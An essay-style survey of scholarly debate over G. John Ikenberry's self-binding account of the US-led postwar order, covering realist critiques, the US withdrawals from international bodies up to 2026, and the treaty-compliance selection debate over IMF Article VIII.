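# Realist and revisionist critiques of the self-binding account of liberal order

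## The self-binding account of the postwar order

The liberal international order is the set of rules, alliances and economic institutions that the United States has led since 1945. The United States and its partners set up most of it between 1944 and 1951, including the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a security treaty with Japan and other alliances in Asia. The United States was by then far stronger than any of its partners, and political scientists still disagree about why such a powerful state would build institutions whose rules also applied to it.

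One answer is the self-binding account, in which a powerful state deliberately accepts institutional limits on its future use of power in return for the cooperation of others. On this account, the United States made its power acceptable by limiting it, and its leadership lasted longer and took less effort to maintain as a result. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton University, did the most to develop the account. He gave an early version in the article *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) and the full theory in the book *After Victory* (2000), which reached readers in spring 2001.

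In this literature, an order is the rules, institutions and settled expectations through which a group of states runs its relations. The hegemon is the state that leads the order and has far more power than the others. Institutions include formal organisations such as NATO, as well as the informal rules and routines that shape what governments can do. A binding institution is one that, according to its defenders, limits what its strongest member can do.

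Realists explain state behaviour mainly by power and security, because no authority stands above states to protect them. Some realists, following Kenneth Waltz, expect states to balance against whichever state grows too strong. Others, following Robert Gilpin, expect a hegemon to write the rules, and the rules to give way when it declines. Liberal institutionalists, chiefly Robert Keohane, agree that states pursue their own interests but think institutions help them cooperate by supplying information and making it less tempting to cheat. Ikenberry takes up the realist problem of how very unequal states can live together, and answers it with the institutions that liberals emphasise. Keohane thought institutions mattered most once the hegemon had declined, whereas Ikenberry wanted to know what they do at the start, when it is strongest.

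### Three options and two fears

Ikenberry begins with the aftermath of great wars, above all those that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Such a war destroys the old rules and leaves one state with a sudden surplus of power, which he compares to a windfall. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to prevail in every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can use its power to found a lasting order that the others will support willingly.

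Such an order is difficult to found because weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate or abandon them. European leaders had both worries about the United States in 1919. Reassurances do little to ease either fear, since no court can enforce a hegemon's promises. The winner needs a way to make domination and withdrawal visibly harder for itself.

Ikenberry calls the result a "constitutional" order, and he means the comparison with domestic politics seriously. A party that loses an election under a working constitution loses office for a few years, but it keeps its property, its liberty and its chance of winning next time, so it can accept defeat. Constitutional orders, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power". He contrasts them with orders that rest on a balance of power, where only rival strength restrains a state, and with orders that rest on a hegemon's coercion,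 where little restrains the hegemon. Orders can be more or less constitutional, and he presents the model as an ideal type that he says no actual settlement has fully matched.

### How the bargain works

A victorious state's relative power is unlikely to be as great again once its defeated or exhausted rivals recover. Its leaders therefore have a reason to trade some of their current power for rules that will still favour their country in thirty years. Ikenberry explains this trade most plainly in his May 2018 preface to a new edition of *After Victory*, which also opens the Polish translation, *Po zwycięstwie*. His example is the International Monetary Fund, which both strengthens and prolongs American economic influence. The hegemon also benefits more immediately, because it needs fewer resources to enforce an order that others accept.

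Weaker states that expect the hegemon to decline have a reason to refuse the bargain, since they could wait and get better terms later. Ikenberry replies that the two sides want their gains at different times. Countries rebuilding after a war need help and protection now, and they can hope to renegotiate once they have recovered. The hegemon can give something up now and wants the benefits later. By the same reasoning, he argues in *After Victory* that a very large gap in power makes a bargain easier, because the strong state has more to offer and the weak states have more to fear from going without one.

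The weaker states get institutions that give them a voice, meaning regular channels through which they can argue with the hegemon, learn its plans and sometimes change them. These institutions also become hard to leave, for the hegemon as well as for the weaker states. Ikenberry gives two reasons why leaving should get harder. As economies and armed forces become more entangled, a government that breaks away gives up more. Groups inside each country also come to depend on the arrangement (an exporter with foreign customers, say, or a defence ministry whose plans assume allied bases), and they resist leaders who want to quit. This is lock-in, the claim that institutions become harder to leave over time and so outlast the balance of power that produced them. Ikenberry also uses the term for the hegemon's success in committing *other* states to policies it likes. The two senses are easy to confuse,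 but only the first concerns limits on the hegemon.

His best example of binding is the European Coal and Steel Community. France feared a German revival after the war, so it sought joint control of the coal and steel industries on which German rearmament would depend. This is a persuasive case of institutions making aggression harder, but it concerns Germany, which had just lost a war, and does not establish that institutions bound the United States in a similar way.

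Weaker states have grounds to consent to the hegemon's order because they have a voice in it and leaving is difficult. They join the order instead of forming a coalition against it, so the hegemon can lead with less coercion. The order should therefore survive even if the leader weakens or the circumstances that first held the members together disappear. Ikenberry pointed to the 1990s, when NATO outlived the Soviet Union and America's allies did not turn against the United States, even though it no longer had an equal.

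Ikenberry says outright that the United States tried to commit other states while leaving itself as free as possible. It accepted limits on its own conduct to get the others to sign, so the self-binding account does not depend on American generosity.

### Why democracies should be better at it

A binding promise has to be believable, and Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more believable ones. Foreign governments can follow an open political system and see policy changes coming. They can also lobby it, and an ally unhappy with the White House could talk to other people in Washington. Ikenberry calls agreements between democracies "stickier" because so many people on both sides help maintain them.

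Ikenberry uses three main cases to argue that a binding settlement is more likely when the power gap is wide and the leading states are democracies. In 1815 Britain tried to tie the European powers together, but a proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because the governments involved could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander I, for example, controlled Russian foreign policy so personally that Russia's promises were only about as reliable as his current opinion. In 1919 several of the leading powers were democracies, and Ikenberry believes that an institutional settlement was possible. He blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed chances. In 1945 the power gap was wider, the main partners were or became democracies, and the settlement held.

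Three cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Only one is a clear success, and it came just as the Cold War was giving the same countries another strong reason to cooperate. Ikenberry accepts that this makes the effect of institutions hard to isolate before 1989, so he relies heavily on what happened afterwards. His treatment of 1919 is also a little convenient, because if the conditions were roughly right and personalities spoiled the outcome, then personalities matter more than his theory allows.

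### What Ikenberry changed

The book came out shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The administration of George W. Bush treated the postwar institutions largely as a burden, and in 2003 it went to war in Iraq with a "coalition of the willing". In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry called this an extraordinary puzzle for his argument and distinguished two versions of the argument. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so tightly into alliances and institutions that it could not break away. In the weak version, a president could try to break away but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did.

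The weak version of the theory is far easier to believe but harder to test, because nearly every unilateral act has some drawbacks. These support the theory only if they are serious enough to change what governments do next. Ikenberry cautiously suggests that Bush's second term may show this, since the administration backed away from some of its earlier policies.

In a less noticed concession, Ikenberry describes the postwar system in the 2011 book's opening chapter, *Crisis of the Old Order*, as a hierarchy with liberal features, in which the United States had special privileges as well as duties. He attributes the system's troubles to a problem of authority, since many states still want open, rule-based relations but no longer take American direction of them for granted. He also grants that the United States had somewhat less reason to bind itself once it had no rival. This is hard to reconcile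 with the earlier claim that a bigger lead makes a bargain easier, unless leading states bind themselves because they expect to decline. Ikenberry does say that the incentive grows again when American leaders see their advantage slipping, and his 2018 preface mentions Bush officials who thought that American dominance might reinforce itself, a belief that would give leaders little reason to prepare for its end.

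Donald Trump's first term prompted Ikenberry to review the theory more thoroughly, in that preface and in the essay *Reflections on After Victory* (2019). In the preface he writes that he sees no evidence for the strong version of the theory, in which formal rules bind states as they bind parties in a constitutional democracy. He proposes a looser version, in which states that share an institution start a political process that may produce restraint through everyday bargaining, domestic groups with a stake in the commitment, and officials who gradually come to see allied influence as legitimate. He adds that the original theory neglected domestic politics and was too hopeful about liberal democracies. But he also notes that NATO and most other institutions were still working, and that allied leaders reacted to Trump as people do when someone breaks an agreement, which suggests they thought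 there was one.

By the time of *A World Safe for Democracy* (2020), Ikenberry was writing about liberal internationalism as a whole and treated American leadership as one part of its history. Separating the two means that the order could survive if the United States lost interest in it. He defended the distinction in February 2026 in Maben's interview *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), but admitted that the order has worked best with a powerful state behind it. He also said that a collapse was now more likely than he had thought in 2018, and that allies would remain wary under the next president because they had already seen Trump return once. Polarised societies, he said, find it harder to make international commitments. This seriously weakens the argument about democracies, because even if open politics lets foreigners watch a promise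 being made, voters can still cancel it through elections.

### The five claims in dispute

Realists and revisionists (here, historians and theorists who dispute the favourable account of the postwar order) rarely attack the whole account at once. In *The Rules-Based International Order*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) concludes that the American government did not set out during or just after the war to build a liberal order. If he is right, at least some of what followed was not deliberate. Most of the argument, though, concerns five claims that the self-binding account needs.

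1. **The institutions limit the hegemon.** Randall Schweller, an early realist critic, asked whether institutions could ever have enough independence from the leading state to restrain it. Trachtenberg finds that they mattered much less than many writers suppose, and that they could even be destabilising. Ikenberry's own retreat from the strong version gives up part of this ground.

2. **The limits are costly to it.** A rule against something a state never wanted to do is cheap restraint, and tells its partners almost nothing. The telling cases are ones of costly compliance, where the state keeps a rule although breaking it would have served its immediate interest better. A long list of treaties signed does not separate the two.

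3. **Nothing else explains its restraint.** The claim can be weaker than it sounds, since institutions need only add something that other causes leave out. But a hegemon with a dangerous enemy, or one that profits from open markets anyway, might treat its allies well with no institutions to hold it back.

4. **Weaker states consented.** Ikenberry needs consent because it is what turns power into legitimate authority. His weaker states, however, are poor, frightened and in a hurry, and he makes their need part of the reason they agree. Critics ask how much an agreement reached on those terms can tell us about legitimacy.

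5. **The bargain covered the world.** Ikenberry mostly does not say this. He places the bargain among the industrial democracies of North America, Western Europe and Japan, and his 2018 preface concedes that the United States practised harsher, more imperial forms of domination in Latin America and the Middle East. The wider claim comes in with phrases such as "world order", and with the habit of treating what was true of West Germany as true of the system. Evidence from Latin America therefore counts heavily against that habit, and much less against the narrower theory of 2001.

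## The realist argument that institutions cannot bind the state that leads them

Realists rejected the claim that institutions limit the hegemon well before Ikenberry built a theory on it. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case during Bill Clinton's presidency, when Western governments hoped to keep Europe peaceful by extending NATO and other institutions eastward. Mearsheimer (1994) answered in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior" and would do little to keep the peace.

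He starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack the others, and none can be certain what the others intend. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. Together, these assumptions give each state reasons to fear the others, to rely on itself and to seek more power than its rivals have, though no single assumption makes a state aggressive. States still cooperate, but they worry that a partner will cheat, or that even an honest partner will gain more than they do.

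Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete. Each state has to choose to obey them. The most powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of world power. His example is NATO, which he calls "an American tool for managing power". He credits the balance between the two superpowers with keeping Europe stable during the Cold War, and he expected NATO to disappear or take a new form once that balance was gone.

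Mearsheimer was writing about war and peace and did not ask whether institutions can restrain a hegemon. But his argument implies that they cannot, because if rules have no independent effect on states in general, they are unlikely to restrain the state that did most to write them.

### Why states pay for institutions

In 1990 Mearsheimer wrote that the United States would probably leave Europe once there was no Soviet threat to keep it there, and that NATO might then fall apart. He also expected the European Community to weaken. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin began their reply, *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), with these failed forecasts, pointing out that both organizations were expanding.

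Keohane and Martin asked why governments put so much money and reputation into institutions that supposedly make no difference. Mearsheimer argued that American leaders disliked realism and were therefore receptive to a more comfortable theory. Keohane and Martin found this hard to reconcile with the influence of realist ideas in policy debates, and even harder to reconcile with realism's assumption that states act rationally.

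This is a good reply to someone who thinks institutions do nothing. It does not answer a realist who thinks they work on everyone except the hegemon, because a hegemon would gladly support institutions that control other states. Most of the evidence that Keohane and Martin cite also concerns other states. New treaty rules on tanker design reduced the oil that ships deliberately discharged at sea. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain got its European partners to maintain sanctions on Argentina partly because the European Community made it possible to link sanctions to contributions to the Community's budget. John Duffield's research on NATO comes closest to addressing the hegemon. He found that the alliance made American commitments more credible and kept its members' conventional forces at steadier levels than theories based on power alone could explain. These findings are a reason to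 worry less that the United States will leave, but they are little evidence that NATO limited how it used its power.

Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions make a difference in combination with power and interests. They admit that this difference is hard to measure, because states build institutions to suit their interests. They suggest looking for moments when power shifted quickly and institutions stayed roughly the same. The end of the Cold War, on which Ikenberry relies heavily, was such a moment.

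John Ruggie, then at Columbia University, replied in *The False Premise of Realism* (1995) by showing that American leaders repeatedly built institutions after realists had told them not to. George Kennan, then a diplomat in Moscow, urged Washington to abandon the proposals that became the United Nations Charter. He later opposed the general promise of protection in the North Atlantic Treaty, preferring narrow, time-limited commitments. When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, Dwight Eisenhower used the UN to make them withdraw, over the protests of Kennan and Hans Morgenthau, the leading academic realist of the day. The United States also promoted European unification, although a united Europe might have become a serious competitor.

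Ruggie argues that American presidents wanted institutions that would involve the country in distant crises earlier and make future wars less likely. He attributes this to geography rather than idealism. The United States had no powerful neighbours, so a narrow calculation of its interests would usually suggest that a distant crisis did not matter until it was too late to prevent a disaster.

Ruggie's history is awkward for realists who claim to describe how governments behave, but it is weaker evidence of self-binding. Franklin Roosevelt designed the UN's security system for use by the permanent members of the Security Council, not against them, and in 1956 Eisenhower used the UN to restrain his allies. The best support for Ikenberry in Ruggie's article is Senator Robert Taft's vote against the North Atlantic Treaty. Taft opposed the treaty because he believed it would oblige the United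 States for twenty years to defend any member against any attacker. However, the treaty's members pledged only the measures that they themselves judged necessary, which left the American government much discretion.

### Schweller's dilemma

In his review *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* as a "hugely successful first step" in explaining how victorious powers use restraint, but doubted that binding institutions could limit a hegemon. The political scientists Robert Jervis and Henry Nau wrote to the journal about the review, and their letters appeared with Schweller's reply as *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). In his letter, Nau quotes Schweller's central argument that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states".

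With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. An institution binds a strong state only if it makes that state do something it would not otherwise have done.
2. Every institution is either an instrument of the strong state or independent of it.
3. An instrument has the strong state's power behind it, so it can bind weaker states. The strong state will not use that power against itself.
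4. An independent institution does not have that power behind it, and is therefore too weak to bind the strong state.
5. So no institution can bind a strong state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the same reasoning would show that no court can restrain its own government. By that reasoning, a supreme court is the government's instrument if the government controls it, and otherwise too weak to matter, because it has no army and collects no taxes. Yet governments often obey rulings they hate. In July 1974 the United States Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations. He complied, although the recordings ruined him, and he resigned little more than two weeks after the ruling.

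A president is only one part of the state. Nixon needed officials, members of Congress and voters, and many of them would probably have abandoned him if he had defied the court. The second premise therefore overlooks the possibility that an institution may depend on people inside the strong state without being controlled by that state's leaders. The fourth premise also has a gap, because an institution that the strong state does not control might draw on the combined power of the other members.

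It is much less clear that any international institution has this kind of hold over the United States. The European Court of Justice has acquired it over some states. According to research by Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli that Keohane and Martin describe, lawyers and judges in several countries helped the court turn political disputes into legal ones, and European law came to reach deep into national law. But no member leads the European Union as the United States has led the postwar order, and the United States has never accepted an international court with comparable reach into its own law.

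Schweller therefore has not shown that binding is impossible. His argument works better as a claim that, in American politics, the people who would object to breaking an international rule are usually too few or too indifferent to stop a determined president. Ikenberry's theory of lock-in depends on stronger opposition.

### Why allies trusted the United States

Realists who deny that institutions restrain the United States have to explain why its allies did not combine against it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Schweller argued that they had no reason to fear it. The industrial democracies shared goals and values, and the United States had in his view "little history of imperialism or greedy expansion". He thought that Western institutions had lasted because these countries were at peace, and that Ikenberry had reversed cause and effect.

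Nau objected that this is no longer a realist explanation. Realists, including Schweller in the same review, say that great powers tend to expand when they can, and the United States had no serious challenger after the Cold War. Yet Schweller explained its allies' trust by the character of the countries involved. The explanation also conflicts with Mearsheimer's assumption that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, which may change quickly. Schweller may well be right about why the allies felt safe, but if he is, the distribution of power explains much less than realists usually claim.

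Nau instead attributed the trust to state identity, his term for the standards by which a country decides when force is legitimate. He argued that countries with similar standards worry less about differences in strength. He also argued against Ikenberry, just as convincingly, that if a binding settlement depends on a wide power gap and democratic members, then these are its main causes and the institutions are largely a result of them.

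Schweller replied that he had no idea how to determine a country's identity, or how to infer its foreign policy from that identity. Liberal democracies have been isolationist and interventionist, protectionist and in favour of free trade. He also denied that the United States was restraining itself. Since the Cold War it had hurried to enlarge NATO, sent troops to Haiti, Somalia and the Persian Gulf, and fought two wars in the Balkans.

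This list supports Schweller's case against Ikenberry but is hard to reconcile with his own claim that allies trusted the United States because it did not expand. He could answer that none of the expansion he lists came at the allies' expense, which seems broadly true. But that would not explain why such a powerful state spared its allies, and the institutions it shared with them are one possible reason.

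### What institutions might do before a decision

Jervis conceded Schweller's main point, that international institutions are too weak to stop a great power when its leaders decide that their interests require them to break a rule. But he objected that Schweller looked only at the moment of decision. By then, an institution may have spent years changing what leaders want and what they can do.

The simplest way this happens is through habit, as officials become used to working through an institution and carry the routine over to new problems. Jervis does not think habit matters much when vital interests are at stake. Institutions also gain supporters in government departments, interest groups and the public. These supporters influence how leaders see an issue and occasionally become strong enough to put real pressure on them, although he thinks this is unlikely when the issue is crucial and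 top leaders have firm convictions.

Jervis is more persuasive about capabilities, because leaders can only use the tools they have. The armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States neglected chemical weapons in the 1930s, which made the weapons less attractive to political leaders during the Second World War. Jervis suggests that NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, and that this is much of the reason why Germany has no nuclear weapons. But institutions can also give the hegemon tools to do more. He doubts that the United States would have extended guarantees to Eastern and Central Europe without NATO.

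Institutions can also change what people consider normal or desirable. Jervis cites Mikhail Suslov, a hard-line Soviet ideologue who argued against sending troops into Poland in 1981 because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could not change its position. Jervis thinks the same slow learning has affected how Americans see Europe and made them more willing to keep troops there.

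All this changes what states expect of each other, and so the situations in which they have to choose. An institution that could not stop a war during a crisis might still keep relations good enough to prevent the crisis. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was fairly weak, but it lowered tariffs, which increased domestic support for trade. It also got governments used to a mild form of adjudication. Both effects prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization (WTO).

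Jervis gets around Schweller's dilemma, because an institution can influence a state's preferences without being able to overpower it. But his examples mostly concern Germans, other Europeans and Soviet officials. He grants that American power and insularity let the United States resist much of this influence, which he says helps explain why he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

### Schweller's test

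Schweller called Jervis's argument subtle but very difficult to disprove. If the United States breaks a rule, Jervis can say that it would have broken more without institutions. If it keeps a rule, he can say that institutions had already removed the temptation to break it. The most important effect of institutions would be to keep people from even thinking of some options, which leaves little evidence. Jervis himself worried that his argument was loose enough to confuse the influence of institutions with that of history in general.

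Realists have a similar problem. They can explain any rule the United States keeps by saying that the rule suited it, and any rule it breaks by saying that the institution was weak, so a single case is rarely strong evidence against either side.

Schweller therefore proposed looking at behaviour over a long period. If Jervis is right about habit and learning, states should depart from institutional norms less and less often, even while the hegemon is losing power. If Gilpin is right, institutions should weaken along with the hegemon. If departures become more frequent while the hegemon is clearly in decline, Schweller would conclude that the long-run effects of institutions are mostly an illusion, or at least much smaller than Jervis claims. The test requires a declining hegemon because, under either theory, a strong one can make other states comply.

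He had all member states in mind. The hegemon's conduct is a narrower test, but it bears more directly on self-binding, and withdrawals are the easiest departures to count.

### American withdrawals since 2001

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no recent rise. In Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, they put the American total at 18, with never more than two in one year. They count only formal organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat. That definition excludes arms control treaties and the Paris climate agreement, so the table below includes the main departures from such agreements as well as from formal organizations, along with some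 threats and returns.

| Date | American action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Gave notice of leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences | Exit took effect in June 2002 |
| 2003 | Rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after leaving under Ronald Reagan | Left in 2018, returned in 2023 |
| 2018 | Threatened to leave NATO and the Universal Postal Union | Stayed in both |
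| August 2019 | Left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, after accusing Russia of violating it | Treaty ended |
| 2020 | Left the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris agreement, and gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Joe Biden reversed the Paris and WHO decisions in 2021 |
| Early 2025 | Began leaving the WHO and the Paris agreement again, and quit the UN Human Rights Council | No return so far |
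| 2025 | Announced another exit from UNESCO | Due to take effect on 31 December 2026 |
| January 2026 | Ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies | Six are formal organizations |

The January 2026 order covers 31 UN bodies and 35 other organizations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). They include the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as JURIST reported in *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). Only six of the 66 meet the stricter definition, and some of those are obscure, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Even so, six exits in one year would be three times the previous American maximum.

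The trend seems to count against Jervis's argument, and the number of withdrawals probably understates it. Researchers at IDDRI, a French policy institute, calculate that the exits announced between January 2025 and January 2026 account for only 4% of what the United States paid to international organizations in 2023. But overall US payments have fallen steeply since then, and the 2026 budget could be a quarter of 2024's. A government can also stay in an organization and stop it from working, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

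It is harder to say whether the United States was "clearly in decline", as Schweller's test requires. It has lost ground to China since 2001, but its economy has grown faster than those of Japan and most of its large European allies, the countries with which Ikenberry thinks it made the bargain. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when its power was near its peak. Schweller did not say how to measure decline, and with so few cases the result could depend on the measure and starting date chosen.

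The timing does not fit a slow loss of power very well either. The United States left UNESCO under Donald Trump, returned under Biden and announced that it was leaving again under Trump. American power did not fall, recover and fall again over those eight years, so the president's beliefs seem to matter more. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that withdraw from an international organization eventually rejoin it. They also find that declining states are more likely to leave, as a realist might expect, but they explain that these states want to renegotiate while they still have some leverage. A government that leaves in order to change an institution's rules presumably thinks that the rules matter.

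The returns give Jervis's argument only limited support. If decades of membership had created strong habits and constituencies, a new president should have found it harder to leave. The 2026 list does include only a modest number of the roughly 90 formal organizations to which the United States belongs, which may be a slight sign of their influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the State Department and other agencies may have pushed back to protect membership in organizations where the country has a formal voice. That is a guess about what happened inside the administration, and records of its review would be much better evidence than the number of exits.

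The United States has not left the UN, NATO or the World Bank. Jervis would expect it to stay because these are the organizations in which it is most deeply involved. Schweller would expect the same because, as Good Authority's explainer notes, it has considerable power in them. NATO offers slightly more evidence for choosing between these explanations. After Trump threatened to leave in 2018, other members sped up their plans to spend 2% of GDP on defence, presumably because they had more to lose from an American exit than the United States did. Ikenberry was right that entanglement makes leaving an institution damaging, but in this case the prospect of that damage gave the United States more power over its allies.

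## The argument that hegemons accept only constraints they can afford

Governments choose which rules to accept, and they can choose rules they would have followed anyway. Defenders of institutions often point out in support of them that governments rarely withdraw from organizations and that most members follow most of the rules. If governments have chosen rules they would have followed anyway, high compliance shows that they chose carefully, but it is very weak evidence of how they would behave if a rule began to harm their interests.

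This selection problem is worse for a hegemon, which has the most influence over what the rules require. The argument is more modest than Schweller's because it leaves open whether an institution can bind a strong state. It implies only that a good record of compliance is not evidence that one has.

### Deep and shallow agreements

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the argument its standard form in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague texts, weak administration or events beyond any government's control.

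Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn. A test of whether rehearsals matter has to account for the difficulty of the music.

The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far its terms would change states' behavior. Nobody can observe depth directly, so they suggest comparing a treaty's terms with conditions when states signed it, or with the trend beforehand. By this standard, many well-kept treaties are shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying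 chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it.

There are exceptions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole category of weapons, and the later START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40%, although neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because they are measured against a Soviet system that was disappearing. They may be right, but a critic could explain away almost any deep treaty by finding that one signatory had already changed its mind.

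They argue that states will keep a demanding rule only if breaking it brings a serious penalty, not that treaties never change behaviour. In trade and European integration, they find that enforcement grew stronger as commitments became steadily more demanding.

### When a state keeps a rule

Suppose a state would gain *g* by breaking a rule and lose *L* as a result, through retaliation, a damaged reputation and trouble at home. The state keeps the rule when *g* is no larger than *L*. As Downs and colleagues point out, the penalty only has to match the violator's gain, not the harm to the victim.

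They illustrate the condition with two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100% if they had no agreement. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other raises its own tariff again for a number of periods. Suppose that the agreement is worth *c* to each country in every period, and that the interest rate is 5%, so that a benefit one period away is worth about 0.95 of the same benefit today. Retaliation lasting *n* periods then costs the cheat

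*L* = *c*(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The cheater loses about 1.85*c* from two periods of retaliation and 19*c* from permanent retaliation. As the agreed tariff cut gets bigger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of the agreement. In the example, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37%.

Under this rule, compliance reveals nothing about *L* when *g* is close to zero, because a state will comply whether *L* is huge or tiny. When *g* is large, compliance means that *L* was at least as large, and a breach means that it was smaller. These inferences require separate evidence of what the state stood to gain and lose. If both are inferred from what the state did, the rule will fit any behavior.

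A hegemon loses little by accepting a limit if the rule forbids little that it wants to do, or if nobody can punish it much for a breach. Trade retaliation illustrates the second case. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, according to figures that Downs and colleagues cite. Few of its partners could threaten the United States as effectively, though adverse trade rulings sometimes gave them a chance to try. Ikenberry's account must therefore rely heavily on reputation and domestic opposition to explain what restrains a hegemon.

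### Does signing change anything?

The most detailed dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts it promises, among other things, not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. For example, if an importer owes money to a foreign supplier, the government must let the importer obtain the foreign currency to pay. Members decide when to accept this obligation, but they cannot formally revoke it. The Fund does not directly reward acceptance, and it rarely punishes a breach.

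Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that acceptance raises *L* because investors and traders notice when a government breaks a legal promise and can take their business elsewhere. She compared up to 133 countries over an average of about 20 years each, controlling for economic growth, reserves, swings in export and import prices, and how long a country had gone without restrictions. She estimated that a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87% probability of imposing restrictions, compared with 69% for an otherwise similar country that had accepted it. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last restricted payments, and had almost vanished after six years.

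von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that the countries that sign mostly have a low *g* to begin with. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. During those years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The Fund had encouraged exactly this sequence, by asking governments to remove their restrictions first and accept the legal obligation afterwards.

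Simmons's method controlled for differences that she could measure, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure and could explain both its signature and its later conduct. Von Stein therefore estimated equations for the decision to sign, restrictions by signatories, and restrictions by non-signatories together, allowing the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with those of restrictions. Among signatories, the unmeasured factors that made signing more likely were strongly correlated with those that made payment restrictions less likely. With this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the original estimate to selection.

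She thought the treaty could still be useful. If becoming a signatory takes enough effort to deter governments that do not mean to comply, investors can use a signature to identify those that do. But a treaty of this kind does not make those governments more reliable.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government might remove restrictions before signing to make sure it can keep its promise, in which case the early improvement is partly an effect of the treaty. They also found technical faults in the new method, including a variable that predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they reran the model without correcting for selection, the effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 percentage points. Most of the gap between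 the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

In a different design, they then tried to match each of 66 signatories with a six-year stretch in the history of a country that was not signing but was otherwise very similar, including in its openness to foreign capital and its membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments.

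Article VIII probably did change some governments' behaviour, but nobody knows by how much. The 95% confidence interval around the 24.2-point estimate runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and about a third of the signatories had no good match. Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge that matching cannot remove the influence of unmeasured factors. Their strongest point is that, even by the smallest estimates in the dispute, signing cut the probability of new restrictions from 24% to 11% one year after a country last had them.

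This supports the view that treaties matter, but it helps Ikenberry less. In Simmons's results, democracy made little or no difference to compliance once she allowed for other factors, while a strong domestic rule of law made a large difference. This suggests that Ikenberry's argument about democracies may depend more on their courts than on their elections. The United States is one of the 38 members she lists with perfect records, but its record was probably easy to keep, because a country whose own currency is accepted almost everywhere has little need to ration foreign money. The fear of losing investors' confidence, which Simmons describes as the mechanism, is also likely to be stronger in a small economy that depends on foreign lenders.

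### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much more we can learn from one difficult case than from many easy ones. Suppose one hypothesis is that rules bind a hegemon, so it keeps 95% of its commitments when little is at stake and 60% when a lot is. The other is that it keeps commitments mainly when doing so is easy, so it also keeps 95% when little is at stake, but only 10% when a lot is. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio between its probabilities under the two hypotheses.

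| One observed case | Probability if rules bind | Probability if restraint is cheap | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a low-stakes rule | 95% | 95% | None |
| Keeps a high-stakes rule | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 for "rules bind" |
| Breaks a high-stakes rule | 40% | 90% | 2.25 to 1 for "restraint is cheap" |

Twenty or even two hundred promises kept at low stakes do not change the odds between the two hypotheses, because that record is equally probable under both. For someone who began with no preference between them, one case of compliance at high stakes would raise confidence that rules bind to about 86%, while one breach at high stakes would raise confidence that hegemons accept only minor constraints to about 69%.

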